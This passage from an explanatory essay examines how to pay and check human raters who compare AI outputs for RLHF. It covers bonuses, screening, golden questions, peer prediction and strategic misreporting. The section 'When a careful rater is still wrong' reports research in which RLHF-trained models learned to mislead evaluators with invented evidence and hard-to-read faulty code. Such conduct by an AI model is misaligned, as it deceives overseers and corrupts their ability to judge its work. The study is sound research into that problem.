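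This pattern may also explain an apparent contradiction in earlier work. Yin, Chen and Sun, in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013), found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort, although workers did better when the bonus rose between two tasks and worse when it fell. According to Ho and colleagues, the smallest bonus in that study was four times the base payment and every group received one, so the study couldn't compare a bonus with no bonus.

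Larger bonuses did not help on every task. Ho and colleagues asked 220 people to transcribe handwriting and 400 to transcribe short recordings of speakers with heavy accents, and bonuses made no clear difference to either. Workers already got about 95% of the handwriting right, which left little room to improve. They got only about 75% of the speech right, but listening for longer apparently didn't help them make out the words.

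Ho and colleagues recommend a small trial at fixed pay before offering bonuses, to see whether people who spend longer do better work. In proofreading, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, but in both transcription tasks time and quality were unrelated. A developer could run the same check on its raters, using comparisons that experts have already judged. Even if slower raters did better, paying hasty people to slow down might not make them equally good, because conscientious people may both work slowly and judge well.

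Rating model outputs probably includes some tasks where extra effort improves the result and some where it doesn't. A bonus could help when a rater can find an invented quotation by looking it up. It is less likely to help a rater who doesn't know enough chemistry to follow an answer, much as the transcribers had difficulty with unfamiliar accents. A rater choosing between two friendly tones may have nothing more to learn by working harder.

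### Choosing and training raters instead

If a rater lacks the skill for a task, a developer can find someone else or teach the rater. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015) compared both options with paying bonuses. Workers estimated how many people were in a photograph, rated the sentiment of tweets, picked the word that didn't belong in a list or judged whether a tweet was credible. In each of 34 conditions, 40 workers made 50 judgements each, for a total of 68,000.

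The screening was a short reading test with a pass mark of four out of five. The training explained how to judge the items, gave examples and required eight correct judgements out of ten. The bonus doubled a worker's pay for closely matching the most common answers of 39 others. Screening and training both improved the work, and the combination did well on all the tasks. The bonus helped in the simplest conditions, but added almost nothing once workers had been screened or trained.

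The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat every judgement as independent, although each worker supplied 50. If judgements by the same worker are correlated at even 0.1, the 2,000 judgements in a condition provide about as much information as 340 independent ones. However, the advantage of screening and training appeared in three different tasks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance differences in one group of workers.

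On the credibility task, the researchers compared several further incentives among workers who had all passed the reading test and the training. The bonus for matching the majority ranked first, and the Bayesian truth serum, which had done so well for Shaw, Horton and Chen, ranked last. But this ranking measured quality by agreement with the majority, which is exactly what the winning bonus paid workers for. When the researchers used the judgements of three librarians as the standard instead, they found no significant difference between the schemes.

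The distinction matters more when raters give preferences than when they count people in photographs. Training teaches raters which qualities to look for and, if the instructions cover it, how to weigh them. If the instructions treat long answers as thorough, trained raters will agree more often in preferring long answers. Their judgements will look more reliable, and the reward model will learn the developer's mistake with less noise. Selection and training can therefore have a more direct effect than a bonus on which answers win, and that effect can be good or bad.

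### How the form of payment tilts the answers

Payment can also change answers when it doesn't reward any particular answer. Mao and colleagues showed this with a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search telescope data for planets. A planet dims a star slightly when it passes in front of it, and workers had to mark these dips on a graph of the star's brightness. The researchers had graphs with simulated planets, so they knew where many of the dips were. They randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid per mark, per graph or per minute, at rates meant to make hourly earnings similar.

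| Payment | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Share of marks that were right | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 64% | 49% |
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66% | 45% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71% | 50% |

Workers paid per mark made about 40% more marks than the others, and more of their marks were wrong. Mao and colleagues suggest that someone with a reason to find planets may sincerely see more of them in an ambiguous graph, so these workers weren't necessarily cheating. If a developer paid raters for every fault they reported in an answer, it would probably get more reports of both real and imaginary faults. Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the error, because they would all have the same reason to see faults.

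Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most planets. Workers paid by the minute were the most accurate on both measures, but each graph cost about 4.6 cents, 40% more than under payment per graph. Those paid by the minute also spent more of their time inactive, 15% against about 10%. These findings support Mercor's claim that hourly pay produces better data, at least for this task, and confirm the drawback it concedes.

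A fee per comparison gives raters a similar reason to favour whatever they can judge quickly. Suppose the fee is $1. A rater who spends three minutes reading two answers for tone and general plausibility earns $20 an hour. Checking their factual claims might take twelve minutes, which reduces this to $5 an hour. An hourly wage removes the difference, but a cap on paid time per comparison brings much of it back. At $20 an hour with a five-minute cap, a rater who spends twelve minutes checking is paid $1.67, or about $8.30 an hour.

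A rater who cares about accuracy may still choose the more confident answer when rushed, because confidence is visible at once and accuracy takes time to check. Haste can therefore produce a shared bias towards length, fluency or neat formatting, as well as random errors.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI experiment that used raters' comparisons to train a model to summarise articles. The model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article, and raters scored the results highly. The researchers suspected that the model was exploiting simple rules of thumb the raters relied on. They did not vary the pay, so the experiment cannot show whether different terms would have led to different summaries.

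Paying raters to take more care can reduce a bias only if it comes from saving effort. A developer could test for this by giving the same comparisons to raters working on different terms. If a preference for long answers fades when raters have more paid time, it was probably a shortcut. Otherwise, the raters may just like long answers, or they may lack the knowledge to judge any better.

### An attempt to pay a bias away

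Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, tested whether payment could correct a bias they had introduced. Mechanical Turk workers counted the 34 cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. Some first read that such images contained 60 devices on average. Without a bonus, this false hint increased the error in the workers' average answer from 1.1 to 5.6.

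The researchers then tried paying for agreement. Workers earned 1 cent, plus 4 cents if their count came within one of another worker's. The error fell to 3.3, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Such a bonus can also reward workers for giving a biased answer. For example, a worker might count 34 but, because of the hint, think that another worker has a 40% chance of answering about 60 and only a 30% chance of answering about 34. The expected bonus is then 1.6 cents for reporting 60 and 1.2 cents for reporting 34.

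Their alternative, the peer truth serum, pays more when workers agree on an answer that few people would expect. A match near the average that workers had seen paid only 1 cent, and a match anywhere else paid 6. The same worker could now expect 0.4 cents for reporting 60 and 1.8 cents for reporting 34. A worker who hadn't counted would gain little by avoiding 60, because a match on any other particular number would be unlikely. The error fell to 0.8 under this scheme.

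The peer truth serum showed no sign of doing harm when the hint was correct. With a hint of 34, the error was 2.2 under the scheme and 2.9 without a bonus. If the scheme worked merely by pushing people away from the number in the hint, it should have made the error larger in this case.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Workers without a bonus earned a flat 5 cents, while the bonus schemes advertised only 1 cent plus a possible bonus, which may have attracted different people. When Faltings and colleagues offered a flat 1 cent and no bonus, the error with the false hint was only 2.8. Compared with that group, the peer truth serum reduced the error by 2.0, rather than the 4.8 suggested by the main comparison. The researchers also ran the schemes one after another, without randomly assigning workers to them, and used only one photograph. The difference between the peer truth serum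 and the ordinary bonus for agreement fell just short of statistical significance.

Workers also had to understand what they would earn. With the false hint, workers given a vague promise of a bonus for a "reasonable count" had an error of 6.7, no better than those offered no bonus. The Bayesian truth serum did worst, with an error of 11.7. About 28% of workers under that scheme found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the others. An incentive that depends on a complicated calculation may fail because people can't follow it.

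The peer truth serum worked because workers could overcome the hint by counting, and two careful workers would find much the same evidence in the photograph against the number 60. The researchers also knew in advance which answer the bias favoured, so they could pay less for matches on that answer. A developer that suspects its raters of favouring long answers could likewise pay them more for agreeing on a short one. But if two raters sincerely prefer flattery, reading more carefully won't lead them to agree on the blunt answer. Paying them extra to choose it would change their verdicts without changing their opinions, and the developer would already have to know how often the blunt answer was better. The theory behind payment for agreement addresses some of these difficulties, but it relies on assumptions about what raters believe.

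### When a careful rater is still wrong

Training can also make a rater's work harder, because the model learns from the rater's verdicts. Errors lower the model's reward only when raters notice them. After further training, a larger share of the remaining errors can therefore be hard to see, even if the raters are as careful as before.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers to programming problems and to questions about long texts. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known solutions. After ordinary RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming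 problems.

Nobody had told the models to deceive. On the reading questions, they learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read and could still pass the simple tests people tried. The models are now old and the time limits were tight, so the figures can't be applied to current systems or to specialists with hours to check. They do show that approval can rise while correctness stays the same.

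A bonus for correct verdicts would help only if the evaluators could have found more errors by trying harder. For some answers they probably could, given more time, but the extra time is expensive. At $30 an hour, 100,000 ten-minute judgements cost $500,000, and the same number of one-hour judgements costs $3 million. A model trained on the one-hour verdicts would still earn reward for any errors the evaluators missed.

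## How can a rater be paid when there is no right answer?

A developer can pay a proofreader for each mistake found, but most comparisons between model outputs have no answer key. One careful rater may prefer the shorter of two explanations and another the fuller one, without either being wrong. To pay only for "correct" choices, the developer must first decide whose taste is correct, but paying the same for every choice gives raters no financial reason to read the outputs.

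Careful raters often disagree. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), three students judged 400 pairs of answers as a win, a tie or a loss. They agreed with GPT-4's judgments about 60% of the time, and with one another about as often.

When there is no right answer, you can learn little about raters' effort from how often they disagree. Suppose 70% of careful raters would choose answer A over answer B. Two of them will both choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so they agree on 58% of such comparisons, while someone tossing a coin agrees with either of them on 50%.

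Developers and researchers still use agreement to select raters. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, kept the 16 applicants whose choices on 25 test examples best matched the researchers' own. The researchers later dropped a rater who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Someone choosing at random would agree about that often, but so could a careful rater with unusual preferences.

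### Checking raters against an expert or against themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs*, whose model of attention and guessing appeared earlier, also asks how a developer could measure a rater's attention. The usual method is for an expert to judge some of the same comparisons again. Liu and colleagues show that the rater and the expert then agree at a rate of

agreement = (1 + *c* × η) / 2

Here η is the share of comparisons that the rater reads attentively, and *c* measures how strongly attention raises agreement with the expert. For a comparison on which the expert and careful raters would each choose A 70% of the time, *c* is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons agrees 56.4% of the time. The expert would have to rejudge about 3,800 comparisons for that difference to be twice its standard error.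 If the expert and careful raters each chose A 95% of the time, the two agreement rates would be 90.5% and 82.4%, and about 90 comparisons would be enough.

Liu and colleagues made a similar estimate for four existing datasets. They assumed, generously, that the checker knew exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. In three of the datasets, the checker still needed 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to keep errors reasonably low. For a rater who makes 1,000 judgements a week, a weekly check could mean inspecting a few hundred of them. A developer that could pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the rating instead, but it would then need a way to check them.

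Their alternative is to show raters some comparisons twice and see whether they choose the same answer both times. The formula stays the same, but *c* becomes 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that even an attentive rater in effect guesses the second time. If δ is 2%, a fully attentive rater repeats their choice 99% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons does so 89% of the time. About 40 repeats can distinguish the two raters. The check works equally well for raters with unusual tastes, because it doesn't compare their answers with anyone else's.

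The theory assumes that inattentive raters choose at random, so it leaves out a weakness in the method. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time without reading either one. This rater would get a perfect score for consistency, but the developer would learn only which answers were longer.

*Consistency is Key*, by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, systematically reviewed language-processing research and found that papers commonly measure agreement between raters but rarely measure how stable raters are, meaning how often they agree with their own earlier answers.

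### Why careful raters contradict themselves

Paying for consistency treats a changed answer as a sign of inattention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give reasons to doubt this. They examined two public datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people scored models' answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a request to a model was. When the same person had scored two similar items, the researchers counted the pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By that measure, 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

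Some of the contradictions were extreme. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

Many pairs were only similar, so some differences may have been justified. The evidence is stronger for three pairs of PluriHarms requests that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. People's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

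Ghafouri and colleagues explain inconsistent ratings using survey research, which finds that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention. One person gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a model's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The person might have read the reply closely both times but found it balanced once and evasive the other time. The researchers report that inconsistency persisted even among people who passed attention checks and scored unambiguous items consistently. A bonus for effort may do little to make such raters more consistent, because they have no settled preference to find.

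Selecting raters for consistency can also change what the data show. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The link may be partly arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer that removed inconsistent raters because it assumed they were lazy would still end up with a stricter model, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether that model would be better.

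Two raters may each be perfectly consistent and still measure different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and the other comforting. Both will pass a test that repeats comparisons, and the developer will combine their choices as if they had answered the same question. Clearer instructions could help, but a larger bonus would not.

### What golden questions can test

Golden questions avoid the problem of honest disagreement by testing raters only where careful people agree. The developer mixes comparisons with known answers into ordinary work, without marking them, and pays a bonus to raters who get enough of them right.

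The golden questions need to be clear-cut. Suppose there are 20, and attentive raters answer 95% of them correctly. Someone who guesses half the time will get 72.5% right. If the developer sets the pass mark at 17, nearly all attentive raters pass and most of the guessers fail. If attentive raters give the expected answer only 70% of the time, a half-guesser gives it 60% of the time, and the test works much less well:

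| Golden questions | Pass mark | Attentive raters who pass | Half-guessers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut (95% correct) | 17 of 20 | 98% | 16% |
| Contested (70% give the expected answer) | 14 of 20 | 61% | 25% |

With a $10 bonus, a rater who guesses on half the questions would gain an average of about $8 by answering every question attentively in the first case, and $3.60 in the second. The contested questions also cause 39% of raters who did everything asked of them to miss the bonus.

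Golden questions must also look like ordinary ones, because a rater who can recognise them can answer those carefully and guess on the rest. Survey researchers often use questions that contain an instruction, such as "select the second response", but a rater who skims only for instructions will pass every one.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose using an existing reward model to find comparisons that can serve as golden questions. The developer picks the comparisons on which the reward model is most certain, and people then check the selection. In most of the six datasets the researchers examined, the reward model matched the recorded verdict more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. They recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, partly because raters can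 cheat more easily when the set is small.

They also ran an experiment on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Ninety people each chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. For half the participants, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both golden questions right.

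People who passed ordinary-looking golden questions got 92.2% of the other seven comparisons right, and people who failed them got 81.1%. With the added instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions therefore separated careful people from careless ones by 11 percentage points rather than 7.

The direction fits the theory, but the experiment was small. The difference between those two gaps was 4 points, and chance alone would typically move it by about 5, even if half of each group had passed. Both groups had the same bonus, so the experiment tests how well the questions sort people, not whether a bonus makes anyone more careful. The seven other comparisons had fairly clear answers too.

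Golden questions need undisputed answers, so they can't test judgement on contested comparisons. They also barely detect bias. Suppose one answer is so much better that an unbiased rater chooses it 98.2% of the time. If the worse answer is flattering, a rater who adds 0.5 in log-odds to flattering answers will still choose the better one 97.1% of the time. The bias lowers the rater's score on the test by about one percentage point, although it shifts choices between equally good answers by 12 points, as in the earlier flattery example.

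Golden questions can reinforce a bias if a reward model selects them. A reward model that favours long answers may be most certain about comparisons in which one answer is much longer, and so select those as golden questions. Raters who choose the shorter answer then risk losing their bonus, unless the people who check the selection notice the pattern.

### A pass-or-fail bonus or pay that rises with the score

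A developer could pay raters a small amount for each golden question they answer correctly or each repeated comparison they judge consistently, instead of setting a pass mark. Economists study such choices as principal-agent problems, in which a principal (here, the developer) pays an agent (the rater) for effort that the principal can't observe.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compared both forms of pay with an ideal in which the developer could see the rater's attention directly and pay for it. Any real scheme falls short because test results depend partly on luck. The theory assumes that raters dislike uncertain pay, so the developer has to pay them extra to accept it. If raters cared only about their average pay, proportional pay would reach the ideal with a single check.

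More checks reduce the role of luck, but they help less under a pass-or-fail bonus, because raters adjust their effort to the pass mark. A rater who guesses on a tenth of comparisons will pass the clear-cut test above about 88% of the time. With 200 golden questions and a pass mark of 170, which is the same proportion, this rater passes more than 99% of the time and can safely keep guessing. To restore the incentive, the developer has to raise the pass mark, but then some careful raters will fail by bad luck.

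Liu and colleagues prove how quickly the developer's loss, compared with the ideal, shrinks as the number of checks *n* grows:

loss with a pass-or-fail bonus ∝ 1 / √(*I* × *n* × log *n*)

loss with proportional pay ∝ 1 / (*I* × *n*)

Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to about 44% under the bonus. No payment rule can shrink the loss at a faster rate than proportional pay. These results apply to large numbers of checks and don't show which scheme costs less with 20. The bonus would do much better if raters could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, but they can usually be a little more or less careful.

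The other term, *I*, is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one check reveals about the rater's attention:

*I* = *c*² / (1 − *c*²η²)

Suppose the developer wants raters to be attentive 90% of the time. For an expert check of the contested comparison described earlier, where *c* was 0.16, *I* is about 0.026. For a repeated comparison with a *c* of 0.98, *I* is about 4.3. Under proportional pay, the developer would need about 165 times as many expert checks as repeats to get equally close to the ideal. The quality of the check can therefore matter far more than the form of payment.

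In simulations with the same four datasets, repeats helped most where preferences were evenly split and less where one answer was clearly better, as expected. These results assume that attentive raters rarely change their minds, which Ghafouri and colleagues' findings call into question, at least for value judgements. Liu and colleagues also did not hire raters to try the two forms of pay. A bonus has practical advantages too, since raters can easily understand it, and the golden-question paper notes that a pass mark gives the developer clearer control over how much effort raters choose to make.

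### Paying raters for agreeing with one another

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to those of other raters, so it needs no expert or answer key. In its simplest form, two raters judge the same comparison and both earn a bonus if they agree.

Paying raters for agreeing with each other discourages minority opinions. Suppose raters know that either 30% or 10% of people would prefer answer B, and consider both equally likely. A rater who prefers B will take that as evidence for the higher figure and expect about 25% of the others to agree. If agreeing with another rater pays $1, reporting B earns 25 cents on average and reporting A earns 75 cents. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) states that paying for agreement reliably encourages honesty only if raters, whatever they think themselves, expect their own answer to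 be the most common one among the others, which raters who know they are in a minority don't.

This also distorts the reward model. If 30% of raters prefer B but two-thirds of them report A, A wins 90% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a log-odds gap of 2.2 instead of 0.85. Agreement between raters rises from 58% to 82%, so the data look more reliable.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to remove the penalty for unusual opinions. Raters give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

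score = ln (actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average (the geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions, so that raters have a reason to make them carefully.

Suppose 30% of raters prefer B. Those raters will have predicted a 25% share for B, and those who prefer A will have predicted about 19%, because they take their own opinion as evidence that B is rare. The average prediction is about 20%. An answer of B therefore scores ln(30/20) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An answer of A scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13, because A was less common than people expected, even though most raters preferred it.

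A rater who prefers B doesn't know whether the true share is 30% or 10%, but can average over both possibilities. Reporting B should earn about 0.12 and reporting A about −0.07. For a rater who prefers A, reporting A should earn about 0.01 and reporting B about −0.20. Both raters do best by giving their real opinion, because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. The scheme uses that difference to reward answers without anyone having to know which is right.

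The original scheme guarantees this only with an unlimited number of raters. Later versions work with as few as three, but a developer couldn't use any of them if only one rater judges each comparison. The predictions also add work and complexity, and the scheme had mixed results in the experiments described earlier.

Other schemes need no predictions because they use each rater's answers to many items. Suppose raters label outputs as safe or harmful, and 80% are safe. Someone who labels everything safe without reading it will agree with a careful colleague 80% of the time. One scheme, correlated agreement, takes the rate at which two raters agree about the same output and subtracts the rate at which their labels match on different outputs. For the rater who labels everything safe, both rates are 80%, so the score is zero. Two careful raters might agree on 90% of outputs, and their labels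 for different outputs would match 68% of the time by chance, so their score would be 0.22.

### How a bonus threshold can undo the incentive to be honest

Under most of these schemes, raters get the highest score on average by answering honestly, provided the other raters are honest too. If pay rises linearly with the score, honesty also earns them the most on average. But developers may prefer to pay a fixed bonus to everyone who scores above some threshold, and Zhang and colleagues show that raters may then do better by answering dishonestly.

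The peer truth serum, which Faltings and his co-authors tried on people counting objects in a photograph, rewards raters for agreeing with each other. In Zhang and colleagues' version, agreement on an answer earns 1 divided by the share of people who normally give that answer. If 80% of labels are normally "safe" and 20% are "harmful", agreeing on "safe" earns 1.25 points and agreeing on "harmful" earns 5. If two careful raters agree on "safe" for 75% of outputs and on "harmful" for 15%, each averages 1.69 points per output. A rater who labels everything harmful matches a careful rater on 20% of outputs and averages 1 point.

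Suppose the developer picks one output at random and pays a bonus only if the rater earned 5 points on it. The honest rater has a 15% chance of the bonus, while the rater who calls everything harmful has a 20% chance, despite a lower average score, and doesn't have to read the outputs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, under which honesty must give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any threshold as every other strategy does. Economists call this stochastic dominance. If S is the score, the condition for every threshold *t* is

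P(S ≥ *t* when honest) ≥ P(S ≥ *t* under any other strategy)

One standard for a scoring scheme is that it encourages honesty however the developer converts scores into pay, as long as a higher score never means lower pay. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the existing schemes they examined meets this standard without strong assumptions about how raters' opinions are related.

One remedy is a lottery for a fixed bonus, in which a rater's chance of winning is their score divided by the highest possible score. In the example, the honest rater wins the bonus 34% of the time and the other rater 20% of the time. But much of a rater's pay now depends on luck, so the bonus is a poor measure of effort. Dividing the work into several batches and holding a lottery for each recovers some of the lost precision.

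Zhang and colleagues devised another scheme, enforced agreement, for questions with two possible answers. The developer decides in advance how many times each answer should appear in a rater's work, and the scheme corrects any excess before calculating the score. If the target is 12 "safe" labels out of 20 and a rater gives 16, the scheme changes four of them, chosen at random, to "harmful". This way, raters gain nothing by overusing the common answer. In simulations with two possible answers, the scheme usually measured effort better than the others that meet the standard, even when the target was a 50–50 split. The guarantee doesn't extend to questions with more than two answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the scheme on paid raters.

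### When every rater takes the same shortcut

A more basic problem with all forms of peer prediction is that a rater has no reason to read the content if everyone else ignores it, because the scheme can reward only how answers relate to each other. In this situation, called an uninformative equilibrium, the answers contain no useful information, but nobody can earn more by changing only their own behaviour.

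Designers of later schemes tried to make honest reporting pay everyone at least as well as any such equilibrium. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that these attempts depend on the unrealistic assumption that raters can observe only one thing about each item. Its main example is students grading one another's essays. Any student can see an essay's length, formatting and number of grammatical errors at a glance. Students can therefore agree with one another by grading on those features alone, without reading the argument or discussing a plan.

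Under the correlated agreement score, raters could earn more for less work if they all picked the longer answer instead of judging carefully. Suppose careful raters agree on 70% of comparisons, and the developer shows the two answers in random order, so choices on different comparisons match half the time. Careful raters score 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. If everyone picks the longer answer, they agree every time and score 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50.

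Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can rule this out if it uses only raters' reports and has no prior information about how those reports should be distributed. Such a scheme can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. They also cite three experiments in which participants mostly answered honestly and one in which participants settled on uninformative answers.

They propose bringing back an expert for a small share of items. If a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, has also graded the essay, the student's reward depends on agreement with that grade. Otherwise the reward is fixed. This makes careful grading worthwhile whatever the other students do. Wright and Leyton-Brown had already helped develop such a system, and a study of its use in a large class over three years found that it worked well.

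Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction to the unchecked items increases the number of checks needed, for every suitable scheme they knew of. Suppose instead that pay for unchecked comparisons is fixed, and that careful reading costs a rater the equivalent of 20 cents per comparison. A careful rater matches the trusted evaluator 80% of the time, while someone who picks the longer answer matches 50% of the time. If each match pays $5, careful reading adds $1.50 to the average reward on a checked comparison. The developer then has to check just over 13% of comparisons to make careful reading worthwhile.

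If each unchecked comparison instead pays a dollar times the correlated agreement score, the shared shortcut earns each rater 30 cents more per unchecked comparison than careful reading does. The developer must then check about 28% of comparisons for careful reading to pay everyone more than the shortcut.

The proof assumes that the trusted evaluator makes random errors but has no bias. A teaching assistant with a marking scheme may come close to this, but an expert choosing between two styles of advice may be swayed by personal taste. Raters who know the expert's tastes could earn more by predicting them than by giving their own opinions. Occasional expert checks therefore suit comparisons where careful reading brings people closer to the same answer, such as whether a summary misstates its source.

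Peer prediction pays for information that raters have in common, even when it reflects a shared bias. Suppose raters sincerely like flattery, and 62% of them choose the flattering answer, though on average they predicted that only 55% would. The Bayesian Truth Serum gives that answer a positive score, ln(62/55), or about 0.12, because it was more popular than predicted. The same raters could also pass clear-cut golden questions and make the same choices when comparisons are repeated. They have read carefully and answered honestly, so the developer pays them in full for data that favour flattery. A trusted evaluator could reveal the bias by judging some of the same comparisons, but only if the evaluator doesn't share it.

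## What if the evaluator has a stake in the result?

Most schemes for paying raters assume that a rater wants to earn money with little effort and doesn't care how the model turns out. But some evaluators do care. For example, a rater may want chatbots to favour a political cause, and a user may enjoy hearing that they are right. A share in profit makes managers fairer because it leads them to want what the owner wants, but an evaluator who wants something different from what the developer wants has a reason to misreport.

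Suppose five raters each state, from 0 to 1, how strongly a model should lean towards warm answers over blunt ones, and the developer uses the average. Four of them average 0.5, and the fifth wants 0.6. If the fifth rater answers honestly, the average is 0.52, but the rater can raise it to 0.6 by reporting 1.0. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) compares this to people giving a 0 or a 10 to pull an overall rating towards their own view.

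The other raters may do the same. Suppose they want 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. If everyone pulls the average towards their own ideal, the lowest rater reports 0, the two highest report 1, and the two in the middle can each report 0.25 to bring the average to 0.5. That is close to the honest result, but the developer can no longer learn what anyone thinks from the reports.

If the developer uses the median, the result stays at 0.5 whether the fifth rater reports 0.6 or 1.0. A rater can shift the median only by reporting a score on the other side of it, which moves the result away from what they want.

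Raters who only choose between two answers can also misreport strategically. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, explain that standard reward modelling combines differing opinions much like a Borda count, a voting rule that in effect adds up each option's head-to-head votes. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. If they all compare every pair honestly, A gets 8 votes, B gets 7 and C gets none. If the two who prefer B pretend to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 and B wins.

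### What a strategyproof method gives up

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether a training method could remove raters' temptation to misreport their preferences. A method is strategyproof if raters can never get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. The existing methods they examined are not strategyproof.

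In one example from the paper, two raters care about different features of an output, such as accuracy and warmth. The model can produce a balanced output, worth 0.5 to each rater, or an accurate but cold one, worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. If both raters report honestly, the model produces the balanced output because its total value is higher, at 1. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, the balanced output's reported total falls to 0.5, below the cold output's 0.75. The model then produces the cold output, and the first rater gains 0.25 while the second loses 0.5.

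A rater can do much more damage by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. If the other raters' preferences are weak enough for this report to outweigh them all, the model may produce outputs almost worthless to everyone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction, where *k* is the number of raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under that theorem, when there are three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule must either let one fixed voter decide or rule out all but two options in advance.

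Suppose five raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. They also share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice would give them a total value of 4.95, but if one rater decided, that rater would pick their own favourite and the total would be only about 1. Choosing that rater at random wouldn't help, and neither would collecting more comparisons. This is a worst case, and the loss is smaller when raters mostly agree.

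Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust every feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their method uses each rater's choices to estimate how much weight that rater gives each feature. It takes the median weight for each feature across raters and picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. If warmth has a clearly positive median weight, the model becomes as warm as possible. A rater who likes warmth can't turn a negative median positive by claiming to like it even more.

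This would be fully strategyproof if the developer knew the reported weights exactly. Because the developer must estimate them from a limited number of comparisons, raters can still gain a little by misreporting. The upper limit on that gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the full range of ways the model might behave. Features are also harder to separate in real text than the theory assumes. For example, a developer can't easily make answers more complete without making them longer.

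A median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose three raters slightly like a chatty style, with a weight of 0.1, and two strongly dislike it, with a weight of −0.9. The average is −0.3, so chattiness reduces total satisfaction, but the median is 0.1, so the model becomes chatty. The paper's proof that the method approaches the best possible model assumes that a large group's median is close to its average. This is true when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but in a group as lopsided as this one, the gap would remain no matter how many raters joined.

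The method needs a lot of data as well. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour, the upper limit on the loss is roughly

√(*d* / *k*) + *k* × √(*d* / *n*)

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. Halving both takes four times as many raters, each making 64 times as many comparisons. The actual loss may be well below this limit. The theory covers only reward functions that add up known features, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more complicated ones to future work.

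### Charging for influence or making raters earn it

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses charges to discourage groups from misreporting their preferences. The groups, such as hospitals or departments of a company, share the cost of training one model. Without charges, a group can usually gain by understating the value of the outputs it likes least. The charges extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves principle, under which each group pays for the satisfaction that the others lose because it takes part.

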